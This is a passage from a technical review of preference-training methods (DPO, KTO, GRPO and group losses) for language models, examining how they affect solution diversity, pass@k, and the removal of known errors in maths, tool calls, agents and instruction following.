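| Exponent a | Success rate | H-ESD | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, keep the reference ratio | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 0, make successes equally likely | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The first row may explain why tie-aware DPO helped so little. The loss for a draw is lowest when the two successes have equal scores, and equal scores also preserve the reference ratio. On BabyAI, the two tie-aware methods reached ESDs of 0.40 and 0.43, close to the first row's 0.42.

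Making all the successes equally likely wasn't the best choice in DDO either. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this target is optimal under two criteria, but some of the successful actions in DDO may have been ones that only the larger model could follow up on. Making those as likely as the rest would lower the smaller model's success rate.

The data also mattered. Without the groups of actions from a shared situation, DDO's success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.87 on BabyAI and from 0.99 to 0.83 on BabaIsAI. Its ESD fell from 0.52 to 0.46 on BabyAI and from 0.47 to 0.35 on BabaIsAI.

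Imitating only the successful actions preserved much of the coverage but gave a much lower success rate than DDO. Averaged over BabyAI and BabaIsAI, imitation with the same number of updates as DDO reached an ESD of 0.44 and a success rate of 0.64, compared with 0.50 and 0.96 for DDO. Training on about seven times as many examples raised imitation's ESD to only 0.47 and its success rate to only 0.72.

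Raising the sampling temperature is a much simpler way to increase variety. Increasing it from 0.6 to 1.5 raised DPO's average ESD from 0.31 to 0.39, almost the same as DDO's. DPO's success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, although Ko and colleagues say that raising the temperature sacrifices success. A higher temperature therefore largely made up for DPO's lower coverage, and DDO's clearer advantage is its higher success rate.

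#### Coverage lost before preference training

Imitation training and DPO both narrow a model. In the simplest BabyAI task, going to a named object, the original model had an ESD of 0.55. Imitating successful runs reduced this to 0.27, and DPO then reduced it to 0.15. DDO reached 0.30, slightly above the imitation-trained reference model but far below the original. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) similarly finds that one family of models lost most of its variety during imitation and another during DPO.

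The labels can also favour one kind of success. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human annotators prefer conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training a model to fit those preferences perfectly would still make it more conventional, and collecting more of the same labels wouldn't help. A checker that only marks answers right or wrong avoids this bias.

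### Rare solutions in online training

In online training, a correct solution can lose probability simply because it doesn't appear in a group. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this can happen. Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p and uses a particular rare method with probability r, which is part of p. The chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures but no example of the rare method is

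(1 − r)^G − (p − r)^G − (1 − p)^G.

The first term is the chance that the rare method is absent. The other two remove the groups whose outputs all succeed or all fail, which give GRPO no signal. If p is 50% and r is 5%, the result is 45% for groups of 2, 71% for groups of 4, 66% for 8, 44% for 16 and 19% for 32. Medium-sized groups are the most likely to train the model without the rare method, because very small groups often produce no update and large groups usually include it.

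A solution can become less likely when it is missing from a sampled group. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, point out that GRPO's weights sum to zero, so in a simplified model with a separate logit for every output, the logits of absent outputs don't change. Their probabilities can still fall, because all the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a model gives 50% to an algebra solution, 5% to a solution that lists the cases, and 45% to wrong answers. A group contains the algebra solution and a wrong answer with a probability of 20%, and training raises the algebra solution's logit by 0.5 and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.5. The total probability of success rises from 55% to 70%, but the probability of listing the cases falls from 5% to 4%. The same can happen with the listwise losses, because their coefficients also sum to zero. The squeezing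 effect can make uncommon solutions even less likely.

Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with different group sizes. They measured pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@256, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. They also collected correct solutions that the original model rarely wrote and used the rise in their negative log-likelihood to measure how much less likely they became during training.

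| Method and group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Rise for rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| GRPO, 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |

With groups of eight, GRPO more than tripled single-attempt accuracy, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the original model when both had 256 attempts per problem. Rare solutions also lost the most probability at this group size. These results broadly agree with the calculation, but it can't predict which group size will be worst because p and r differ between problems and change during training.

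Wu and colleagues' groups of two look better here, since they had the highest pass@256. But they may have scored highest partly because half or more of such groups produce no update, so the model stays closer to where it started.

#### Reducing updates on easy problems

F-GRPO multiplies all of a group's GRPO weights by the square root of the share of attempts that failed. The exponent can vary, but one half was best in seven of nine settings. The factor is 0.79 for a group with three successes out of eight and 0.35 for a group with seven. This makes changes smaller on problems that the model already solves often, where updates mostly reinforce common solutions. The method doesn't identify rare solutions or treat successes within a group differently.

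With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. Plyusov and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models and three training methods (GRPO, DAPO and CISPO, another variant). Pass@256 in maths rose in all nine cases, by an average of 3.9 points, and pass@1 never fell.

Smaller updates may account for much of this gain. GRPO with a lower learning rate, chosen to match F-GRPO's average reduction in update size, reached a pass@256 of 69.2, more than four fifths of the improvement. Adding a penalty for drifting from the reference model gave 72.0, higher than F-GRPO's 70.3. Both had lower single-attempt accuracy than F-GRPO, at 37.8 and 37.2. The original model's pass@256 was 70.5, so on this measure F-GRPO prevented a loss but added no new abilities.

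Yu and colleagues changed the balance between successes and failures instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with groups of eight, and GRPO's pass@256 again fell below the original model's on two of three maths tests. Multiplying the weights of successes by ten made the model's outputs much less varied and didn't improve on GRPO. Dividing those weights by ten improved pass@k on all three tests and kept pass@256 level with the original model's, but late in training the model could become unstable, with confident wrong answers displacing correct ones. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in which training on successes alone reduced the number of problems solved in many attempts.

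### What pass@k and accuracy can miss

Pass@256 is only an indirect measure of coverage. A model that solves every problem scores 100% whether it uses one method or five on each. The score can also fall without any loss of alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues showed this with mazes in which only the shortest path counted as correct. F-GRPO still raised pass@256 from 67–77% with GRPO to 76–97%, depending on the group size. GRPO scored lower because it had made the single correct path too unlikely in some mazes.

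A more direct test of variety used GPT-5.1 to judge how many different mathematical strategies appeared among correct solutions to the same problem. F-GRPO's solutions were more varied than GRPO's on all four benchmarks judged.

*MS-TTRL* (2026) distinguishes variety in reasoning from variety in final answers. The running example has only one right answer, so correct solutions can vary only in method, and measuring that variety requires deciding when two methods count as different. Variety is easier to measure on tasks with several right answers. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 64 problems that each ask for a combination of four kinds of coin that adds up to a given total. A program can verify each answer and count the distinct correct ones among 128 attempts. On Qwen2.5-7B, F-GRPO was more accurate than the paper's own method, but its correct answers were less varied.

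*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) notes that when a task's exact set of solutions is known, variety can be measured separately from correctness. It also cites earlier results on the ModeBench benchmark, where reinforcement learning with a checker concentrated probability on fewer kinds of correct solution even when accuracy stayed the same or improved, so accuracy can't substitute for measuring coverage.

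The wording of the prompt can also affect these measurements, so a narrow set of answers can reflect either the prompt or the training. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares prompts that suggest how to approach a problem with neutral ones. With neutral prompts, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 0.2 to 0.9 more kinds of solution per eight correct answers on one set of maths problems. For a small Qwen model after training, removing the suggestions from the same kind of problem didn't bring back the missing solutions.

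Leng and colleagues did not measure coverage. Models trained with their four group losses reached similar accuracy, but on nine of the fifteen offline benchmarks they set the sampling temperature to zero, so each model gave only its most likely answer to each question. A model that had settled on one method could score as well as one that still used several.

Their settings would also have hidden much of the difference between MPO and the other losses. They averaged log-probabilities over tokens. With beta at 2 and solutions of 400 tokens, one success's summed log-ratio would have to be 400 higher than another's to produce the worked example's gap between scores of 1 and −1. With smaller gaps, MPO divides its push almost equally among the successes. The likelihood term in their main runs also pushed up every success regardless of its score, which would have helped those that MPO raises least.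 MPO should favor the leading success much more strongly when a developer sums over tokens and leaves out the likelihood term, but no experiment has compared coverage under MPO, Softmax and All-Pairs in a language model.

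## Which approach removes known failures without creating new ones?

Training a model to stop making the sign error in the running example succeeds only if it meets three conditions. The error must become rarer on new problems, not only on the training problems. The model must still solve as many problems as before, including problems of other kinds. It also must not replace the error with a new habit. For example, a model that lists the cases on every problem never makes a sign error in its algebra, but it has replaced the error with a template. A model can also avoid unsafe answers by refusing every request, or meet more formatting rules by writing much longer answers.

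Most studies report average scores, which mainly test whether training creates new failures. Testing whether it removes known ones requires counting each type of error across all outputs. A type's share of all errors can mislead. If 40 of a model's 60 errors concern formatting, the share is 67%. If the model then makes 40 more errors of other kinds, the share falls to 40%, although the number of formatting errors hasn't changed.

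### Planting known errors in tool calls

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, trained models to call tools, which means naming a software function and filling in its parameters. They started from a checklist of eight general errors they wanted to remove, such as a wrong tool name, a missing parameter or an invalid output format, plus examples specific to each tool. A larger model rewrote correct calls so that each contained one of these errors, which gave a success and a failure for the same request.

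The two calls in a pair often differ by only a few tokens. In one example, the failed call only adds the parameter "n": 4. When Cui and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO, the gradient shrank towards zero, and both the correct and incorrect calls lost probability. They attribute the shrinking gradient to the similarity of the calls, because most of what they share cancels out of the update. But the token that differs does not cancel, and when the margin is near zero, DPO weights the pair's gradient by about one half, not zero. The gradient also shrinks when training has successfully separated the pairs, so the plots alone don't show that DPO failed to learn the difference. The correct calls' loss of probability is the clearer problem.

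Their remedy was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which judges each output against a common baseline b instead of against its partner. With equal weights for successes and failures, the loss for a pair is

L = [1 − σ(u(s) − b)] + [1 − σ(b − u(f))].

KTO pushes on an output with strength σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), where z is the output's score minus the baseline. At the start of training this is 0.25 for both outputs, so the first update has the same direction as DPO's. Suppose that later in training the baseline is 0, the success's score has slipped to −0.5 and the failure's has fallen to −4. KTO then pushes the success up with a strength of 0.235 and the failure down with 0.018, while DPO pushes both with 0.029. KTO can therefore still raise the success's score when it has almost stopped lowering the failure's. Cui and colleagues assume in their argument that the success gets the stronger push,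 but at the start this is true only if the developer gives it a larger weight.

KTO raised the average score for tool names and parameters across five test sets from 48.3 to 69.6 on Llama-3-8B and from 64.7 to 73.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, which meets the second condition for tool calling. On the first condition, formatting errors made up a much smaller share of errors on one test set after training. The model's score for naming the right tool on that test set also rose from 40 to 87, so formatting errors probably became rarer in absolute terms too. But the paper gives no task scores for DPO, so it doesn't show how much worse a DPO-trained model would have been at calling tools.

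The choice of errors mattered a lot. On the Seal-Tools test set, four Qwen models averaged 50.5 without this training, 79.0 after KTO with only general errors, and 89.2 after KTO with both general and tool-specific errors. Both KTO runs used the same loss function.

Cui and colleagues also tried putting the checklist in the prompt instead of training on it. When they deleted one type of error from the list, the model made that error more often. But with the full list, it made slightly more errors outside the eight types than it did on average with the shortened lists. This is a small sign that new errors were replacing the listed ones, which the third condition is meant to catch. They did not run the same check after training.

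### Agents that learn from their own failed runs

An agent's own failed runs include errors that nobody thought to put on a checklist. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ETO (Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization), which first trains an agent to imitate expert runs and then lets it attempt the tasks. ETO pairs the agent's failures with successful runs, trains the agent on these pairs with DPO, and repeats the cycle. The paper reported large gains on three complex tasks.

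Later reruns suggest that ETO's gain over imitation depends on how well imitation has already worked. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B averaged 61.3 with imitation and 62.9 with ETO. In *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025), ETO raised Qwen3-4B's average from 40.3 to 59.5. About 60% of that increase came from a database-query test on which the imitation-trained model scored 12.7.

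Jung and colleagues argue that the failed runs used to train ETO are too easy to tell apart from expert runs. If a failed run is obviously bad, DPO can separate it from the expert run without learning what makes a run succeed, and the agent overfits to its few expert examples. One ETO agent, asked to buy a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60, chose an early search result without checking whether it was washable. To get failures closer to success, they trained a second agent on pairs of failed runs, always preferring the one with the higher reward. On the same task, this "failure agent" checked the size, price and washing instructions, but its purchase still earned less than full reward.

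On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, 14.1% of the failure agent's runs were near misses (failures with a reward above 0.6), compared with 5.4% of ETO's runs. Training the main agent on these failures as well as its own raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 59.5 to 66.3. For Llama-2-7B, the paper reports an increase from 58.3 to 64.1, but the four test scores in its table average 63.1.

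If ETO's main problem is overfitting, better failures should help most on unfamiliar tasks. ScienceWorld has separate tests for familiar and unfamiliar scenarios:

| Model | Familiar, ETO | Familiar, with failure agent | Unfamiliar, ETO | Unfamiliar, with failure agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 72.6 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 65.1 | 55.2 | 58.5 |

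Only the smallest Llama model gained more on the unfamiliar scenarios. The near misses helped, but probably not mainly by curing overfitting.

In a control run by Jung and colleagues, adding a second agent didn't help by itself, which supports the view that the kind of failure matters. When they replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained with ordinary ETO, the main Llama agent scored 62.8 on WebShop, compared with 63.0 for ETO alone and 66.7 for the full method.

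The method could make some errors harder to remove, because the main agent also trains on pairs in which both runs failed. The likelihood term applies to the preferred run in every pair, so the agent learns to imitate some failed runs, such as the almost-correct curtain purchase. A strict split into successes and failures would avoid this. Average reward can't show whether this imitation does harm, because a near miss earns most of the points. Jung and colleagues also did not count particular errors before and after training.

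For maths, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes a similar idea called reverse GRPO, which trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Gao and colleagues instead changed which part of a run DPO compares. They divided expert runs into subtasks, such as fetching an apple from the fridge, and had the imitation-trained model attempt each subtask from the same starting point. Each attempt had to contain the same number of actions as the expert's, so DPO couldn't use that number to tell them apart. Their full method, which also used whole runs and single steps, averaged 67.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. It averaged 65.3 without its easy-to-hard training schedule, and ETO averaged 62.9. They call the subtask comparisons "group-level", but each group is a stretch of one run, and the loss is still pairwise.

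### Showing the model where a failed answer would be right

Training a model against a nearly correct response can also suppress what the response got right. Suppose a prompt asks for two bullet points and the model writes three accurate ones. If this response is the rejected one in a DPO pair, training may make clear, accurate lists of three less likely on other prompts too. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second prompt for which the same response is correct.

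The experiment began with 2,000 prompts with requirements that a program can check. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote three responses to each. When a response met some requirements but not all, a stronger model gave a hint and Qwen corrected its answer. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs, with the correction preferred to the failure. For failures that were truthful, complete and coherent, the stronger model then wrote a new prompt describing what the response had achieved. Under the new prompt, the failure became the preferred response and the correction the rejected one. Only 282 of these reverse pairs passed all the checks.

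In one example, the prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock and required an answer in Ukrainian starting with the word "grandfather". The model instead wrote in Ukrainian about Russia, the world's largest country. The new prompt asked for the largest country, in the same language and format, so the correct answer changed from the one about the clock to the one about Russia. Most of the reverse pairs involved simpler mismatches, such as the wrong number of paragraphs or a missing keyword.

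The loss was standard DPO with a beta of 0.1. The table compares the model before training, two checkpoints from DPO on the ordinary pairs, and DPO with the reverse pairs added. Besides IFBench and IFEval, the table includes Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over several turns of conversation, and tau2-bench, which tests an agent in a simulated shop.

| Measure | Before training | DPO, step 60 | DPO, step 100 | With reverse pairs, step 100 |
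|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 33.6 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 90.3 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 85.7 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.5 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 70.5 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 43.8 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 43.8 |
| Tokens per IFBench answer | 1,584 | – | 5,920 | 2,565 |

Ordinary DPO clearly fails the third condition at step 100. Its IFBench answers were 3.7 times as long as before training, but its score rose by less than one point. It also fails the second condition, because it did worse than the untrained model in later turns and on the agent tasks. With the reverse pairs, answers were still 62% longer than before training, but none of the scores in the table fell.

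Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO's long answers are an attempt to cover more of the requirements. Alternatively, DPO may have shifted some probability from both the chosen and rejected responses to text that never properly ends. The evaluation stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and the average length of 5,920 suggests that many answers reached that limit. By step 60, rejected responses had an average score of −8.83, which means that their log-probability had fallen by about 88. By step 100, the chosen responses had also become less likely than under the reference model.

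The evidence that the reverse pairs help is weaker for the errors they were meant to fix. The earlier DPO checkpoint has the best IFBench score in the table, so stopping training sooner would have worked at least as well on that test. At step 100, DPO had also gone through each ordinary pair about 2.2 times, compared with 1.9 times in the mixed run. On IFEval, the lead over DPO was 2.9 points in the main run but only 1.0 point when averaged over three training runs (88.8 versus 87.8). The advantage in later turns is more convincing because it remains when the comparison is with the earlier DPO checkpoint.

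Wang and colleagues ran two control experiments to test whether the new prompts had to match the failures. In the first, they shuffled the prompts among the reverse pairs, and in the second, they replaced them with mechanically altered versions of the original prompts. Third-turn scores recovered to 68.3 and 69.3, so much of the benefit came from having any reverse pairs. But IFBench scores fell to 33.2 and 32.6, below the untrained model's score. Raising the number of reverse pairs from about 20% of the ordinary pairs to 30% also lowered the IFBench score, to 32.8.

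The clearest evidence that the model learned which prompt a response belongs to comes from 146 held-out examples. Under the new prompts, the model trained with ordinary DPO scored the failure above the correction in only 6.8% of cases, and adding the reverse pairs raised this to 62.3%. Both models almost always favoured the correction under the original prompt. These scores measure change from the reference model, not which response the model would write. Wang and colleagues broke the scores down by type of failure but did not count how often each type appeared in the trained models' answers.

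This method doesn't require a pairwise loss. A developer could group several failures under the original prompt and also use each one as a success under its own new prompt.

### Training on failures alone

Two further details of the failure-only training by Zhu and colleagues bear on new habits.

First, failure-only training pushes less on a wrong token as that token becomes rare. In their analysis, the push on the token's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the push is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.01 at 1%. Unlike a loss based on log-probabilities, failure-only training therefore mostly leaves rare tokens alone, which limits the squeezing effect.

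The second is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. On held-out maths problems, entropy stayed close to its original level during failure-only training, dropped quickly with successes only, and declined more gradually with GRPO. This is good evidence that failure-only training did not collapse the model's output into one kind of answer. Entropy may not reveal other changes, such as solutions that are longer but as varied as before.

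The method also worked on Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length but was trained and tested here with that mode off. Failure-only training reached 94.0% on the MATH test in a single attempt, close to GRPO's 93.9% and to the 94.5% the model scores with its reasoning mode on. Training on successes alone brought no improvement.

However, failure-only training removed errors from the training problems more slowly than the other methods. Its share of correct attempts rose but stayed below theirs throughout. Failure-only training also doesn't let the developer choose what replaces a failure. This matters most in an offline run, where suppressing one unsafe answer could make another more likely and no later round would correct it. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, even DPO reduced refusals, although every pair included a preferred output.

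### Choosing failures that cover different errors

A listwise loss can make several kinds of error less likely at once, but only if the group of responses used for training contains them. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a model generates too many responses per prompt to train on them all. It keeps the response with the highest reward as the only success and chooses k of the rest as failures. Its loss is a version of MPO without a reference model.

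The simplest rule takes the k responses with the lowest rewards. With a right-or-wrong checker, all five failures in the running example have the same reward. If k is 3, a random choice has only a 30% chance of including the sign error, the missed condition and the unfinished solution. Gupta and colleagues break ties by choosing responses unlike those already selected, which would raise that chance.

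The second rule converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the responses into k clusters, and takes the lowest-rated response from each. Ideally, each kind of error would form its own cluster, but the clusters reflect overall similarity. Because a sign error is a small detail in a long solution, two algebra solutions could end up in the same cluster even if only one contains the error.

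Coverage also changes how much weight each error gets. With one failure from each cluster, the sign error's share of the initial downward push falls from three fifths to one third. This suits a developer who cares equally about every type of error better than one who wants fewer errors overall.

A third rule chooses the set of failures C that minimises

sum over responses of exp(mean reward − r(y)) · (distance from y to the nearest failure in C).

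If lowering the probability of one response also lowers that of similar ones, the failures chosen for training should be similar to as many bad responses as possible. Gupta and colleagues prove that choosing them this way maximises expected reward under that assumption.

Both rules can select a correct solution as a failure, because they choose from all the responses except the single best one. Suppose responses of the same kind are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the third rule counts a correct solution 37% as much as a wrong one. For k = 3, the rule picks one failure of each kind, as intended. For k = 4, it also picks the second algebra solution, because a second sign error would add nothing. For k = 5, it adds the solution that lists the cases, so training would suppress a correct method. A developer with a reliable checker can easily prevent this by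 clustering only the failures and keeping all the successes.

Gupta and colleagues report a higher win rate than SimPO on AlpacaEval with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That win rate measures general helpfulness, so it can't show whether covering more clusters removed more kinds of error.

### Length as a shortcut in a group loss

*REFA* examines output length, where new habits are easiest to measure. Its loss also extends MPO without a reference model, and averages log-probabilities over tokens so that short outputs don't gain an advantage from having fewer tokens. But averaging creates another problem, because later tokens are usually easier to predict than earlier ones. For Mistral-7B on one dataset, the average negative log-probability per token was 0.49 at the first position measured and 0.34 at token 1,001. Shorter failed outputs therefore tend to be less likely per token, and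 *REFA* argues that a model can reduce the loss by shortening them.

The proof treats a failure's length as something that training can change. In the experiments, the failures were fixed texts, so training could affect length only through the probability of the token that ends a response. *REFA* adds a term to the loss that controls this probability directly. The better of the two versions tested increased the average response length from 1,636 to 1,846. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.4 to 19.9, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 20.2 to 21.6. More than half of the raw gain may therefore reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

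*REFA* addresses the risk of answers that are too short, while Wang and colleagues found that DPO made them far too long. The choice between a pairwise and a listwise loss doesn't by itself determine whether answers get longer or shorter. That also depends on the lengths of the successes and failures and on whether the loss sums or averages over tokens, so a developer has to measure length before and after training with either loss.

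### One failure or three

*STAIF* comes closest to comparing the two kinds of loss on known errors. In its first stage, each instruction has one response that follows all the requirements and three that fail in planned ways. One ignores half of the subjective requirements, such as an encouraging tone, another ignores all of them, and the third contradicts them. The loss compares the successful response with all three failures together. A second stage uses GRPO to train on requirements that a program can check.

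The table compares this method with a version that uses a single failure, so its first-stage loss is the same as DPO's. IFEval and IFBench scores are averages of four measures, and the CFBench score is the percentage of instructions that a model follows completely.

| Model and training | IFEval, one failure | IFEval, three | IFBench, one failure | IFBench, three | CFBench, one failure | CFBench, three |
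|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first stage | 81.7 | 83.6 | 37.2 | 41.7 | 43 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both stages | 87.9 | 89.8 | 45.3 | 47.1 | 46 | 51 |
| Tulu3-8B, first stage | 81.4 | 84.3 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 30 | 33 |
| Tulu3-8B, both stages | 89.6 | 92.0 | 50.5 | 52.7 | 33 | 35 |

Using three failures gave better results in every comparison. Each result comes from one training run, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance because it held across two models and three benchmarks.

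The second condition also holds, because scores for conversation, maths, knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same or improved after both stages. For the first condition, *STAIF* breaks down the Tulu model's results by type of requirement before training, after the first stage and after both. Most types improved, but a few did not. This breakdown is the closest thing to a count of named errors before and after listwise training. However, it doesn't directly measure the errors that the first stage targeted, because IFEval and IFBench test requirements that a program can check, and the planned failures violated subjective requirements. The paper's checks on response quality don't include answer length.

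The experiment also changed two things at once. The larger group has more failures in the loss and more kinds of failure in the data. Suppose that partway through training the success scores 1, and the failures score 0.5 for ignoring half the requirements, −1 for ignoring all of them and −3 for reversing them. The downward push on each failure would be:

| Failure | Joint loss | Average of three DPO losses | DPO on this failure alone |
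|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores half | 0.345 | 0.126 | 0.378 |
| Ignores all | 0.077 | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| Reverses all | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

If DPO trains on only the reversed failure, it has almost stopped learning, and the training does little to correct the more common mistake of ignoring some requirements. Adding the other two failures fixes this whether or not the loss is joint. The joint loss puts 80% of its gradient on the hardest failure, and the average of three DPO losses puts 73% there. The main remaining difference is that the joint loss has a total gradient about 2.5 times as large, which a higher learning rate could partly imitate.

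*STAIF* did not test DPO with three separate pairs, so its gains could come entirely from the wider choice of failures. Leng and colleagues used the same failures for All-Pairs and the other group losses, but they measured benchmark averages, not named errors. None of these studies compares a pairwise loss with a joint loss on the same named failures, and none does so for safety failures such as harmful answers or needless refusals.
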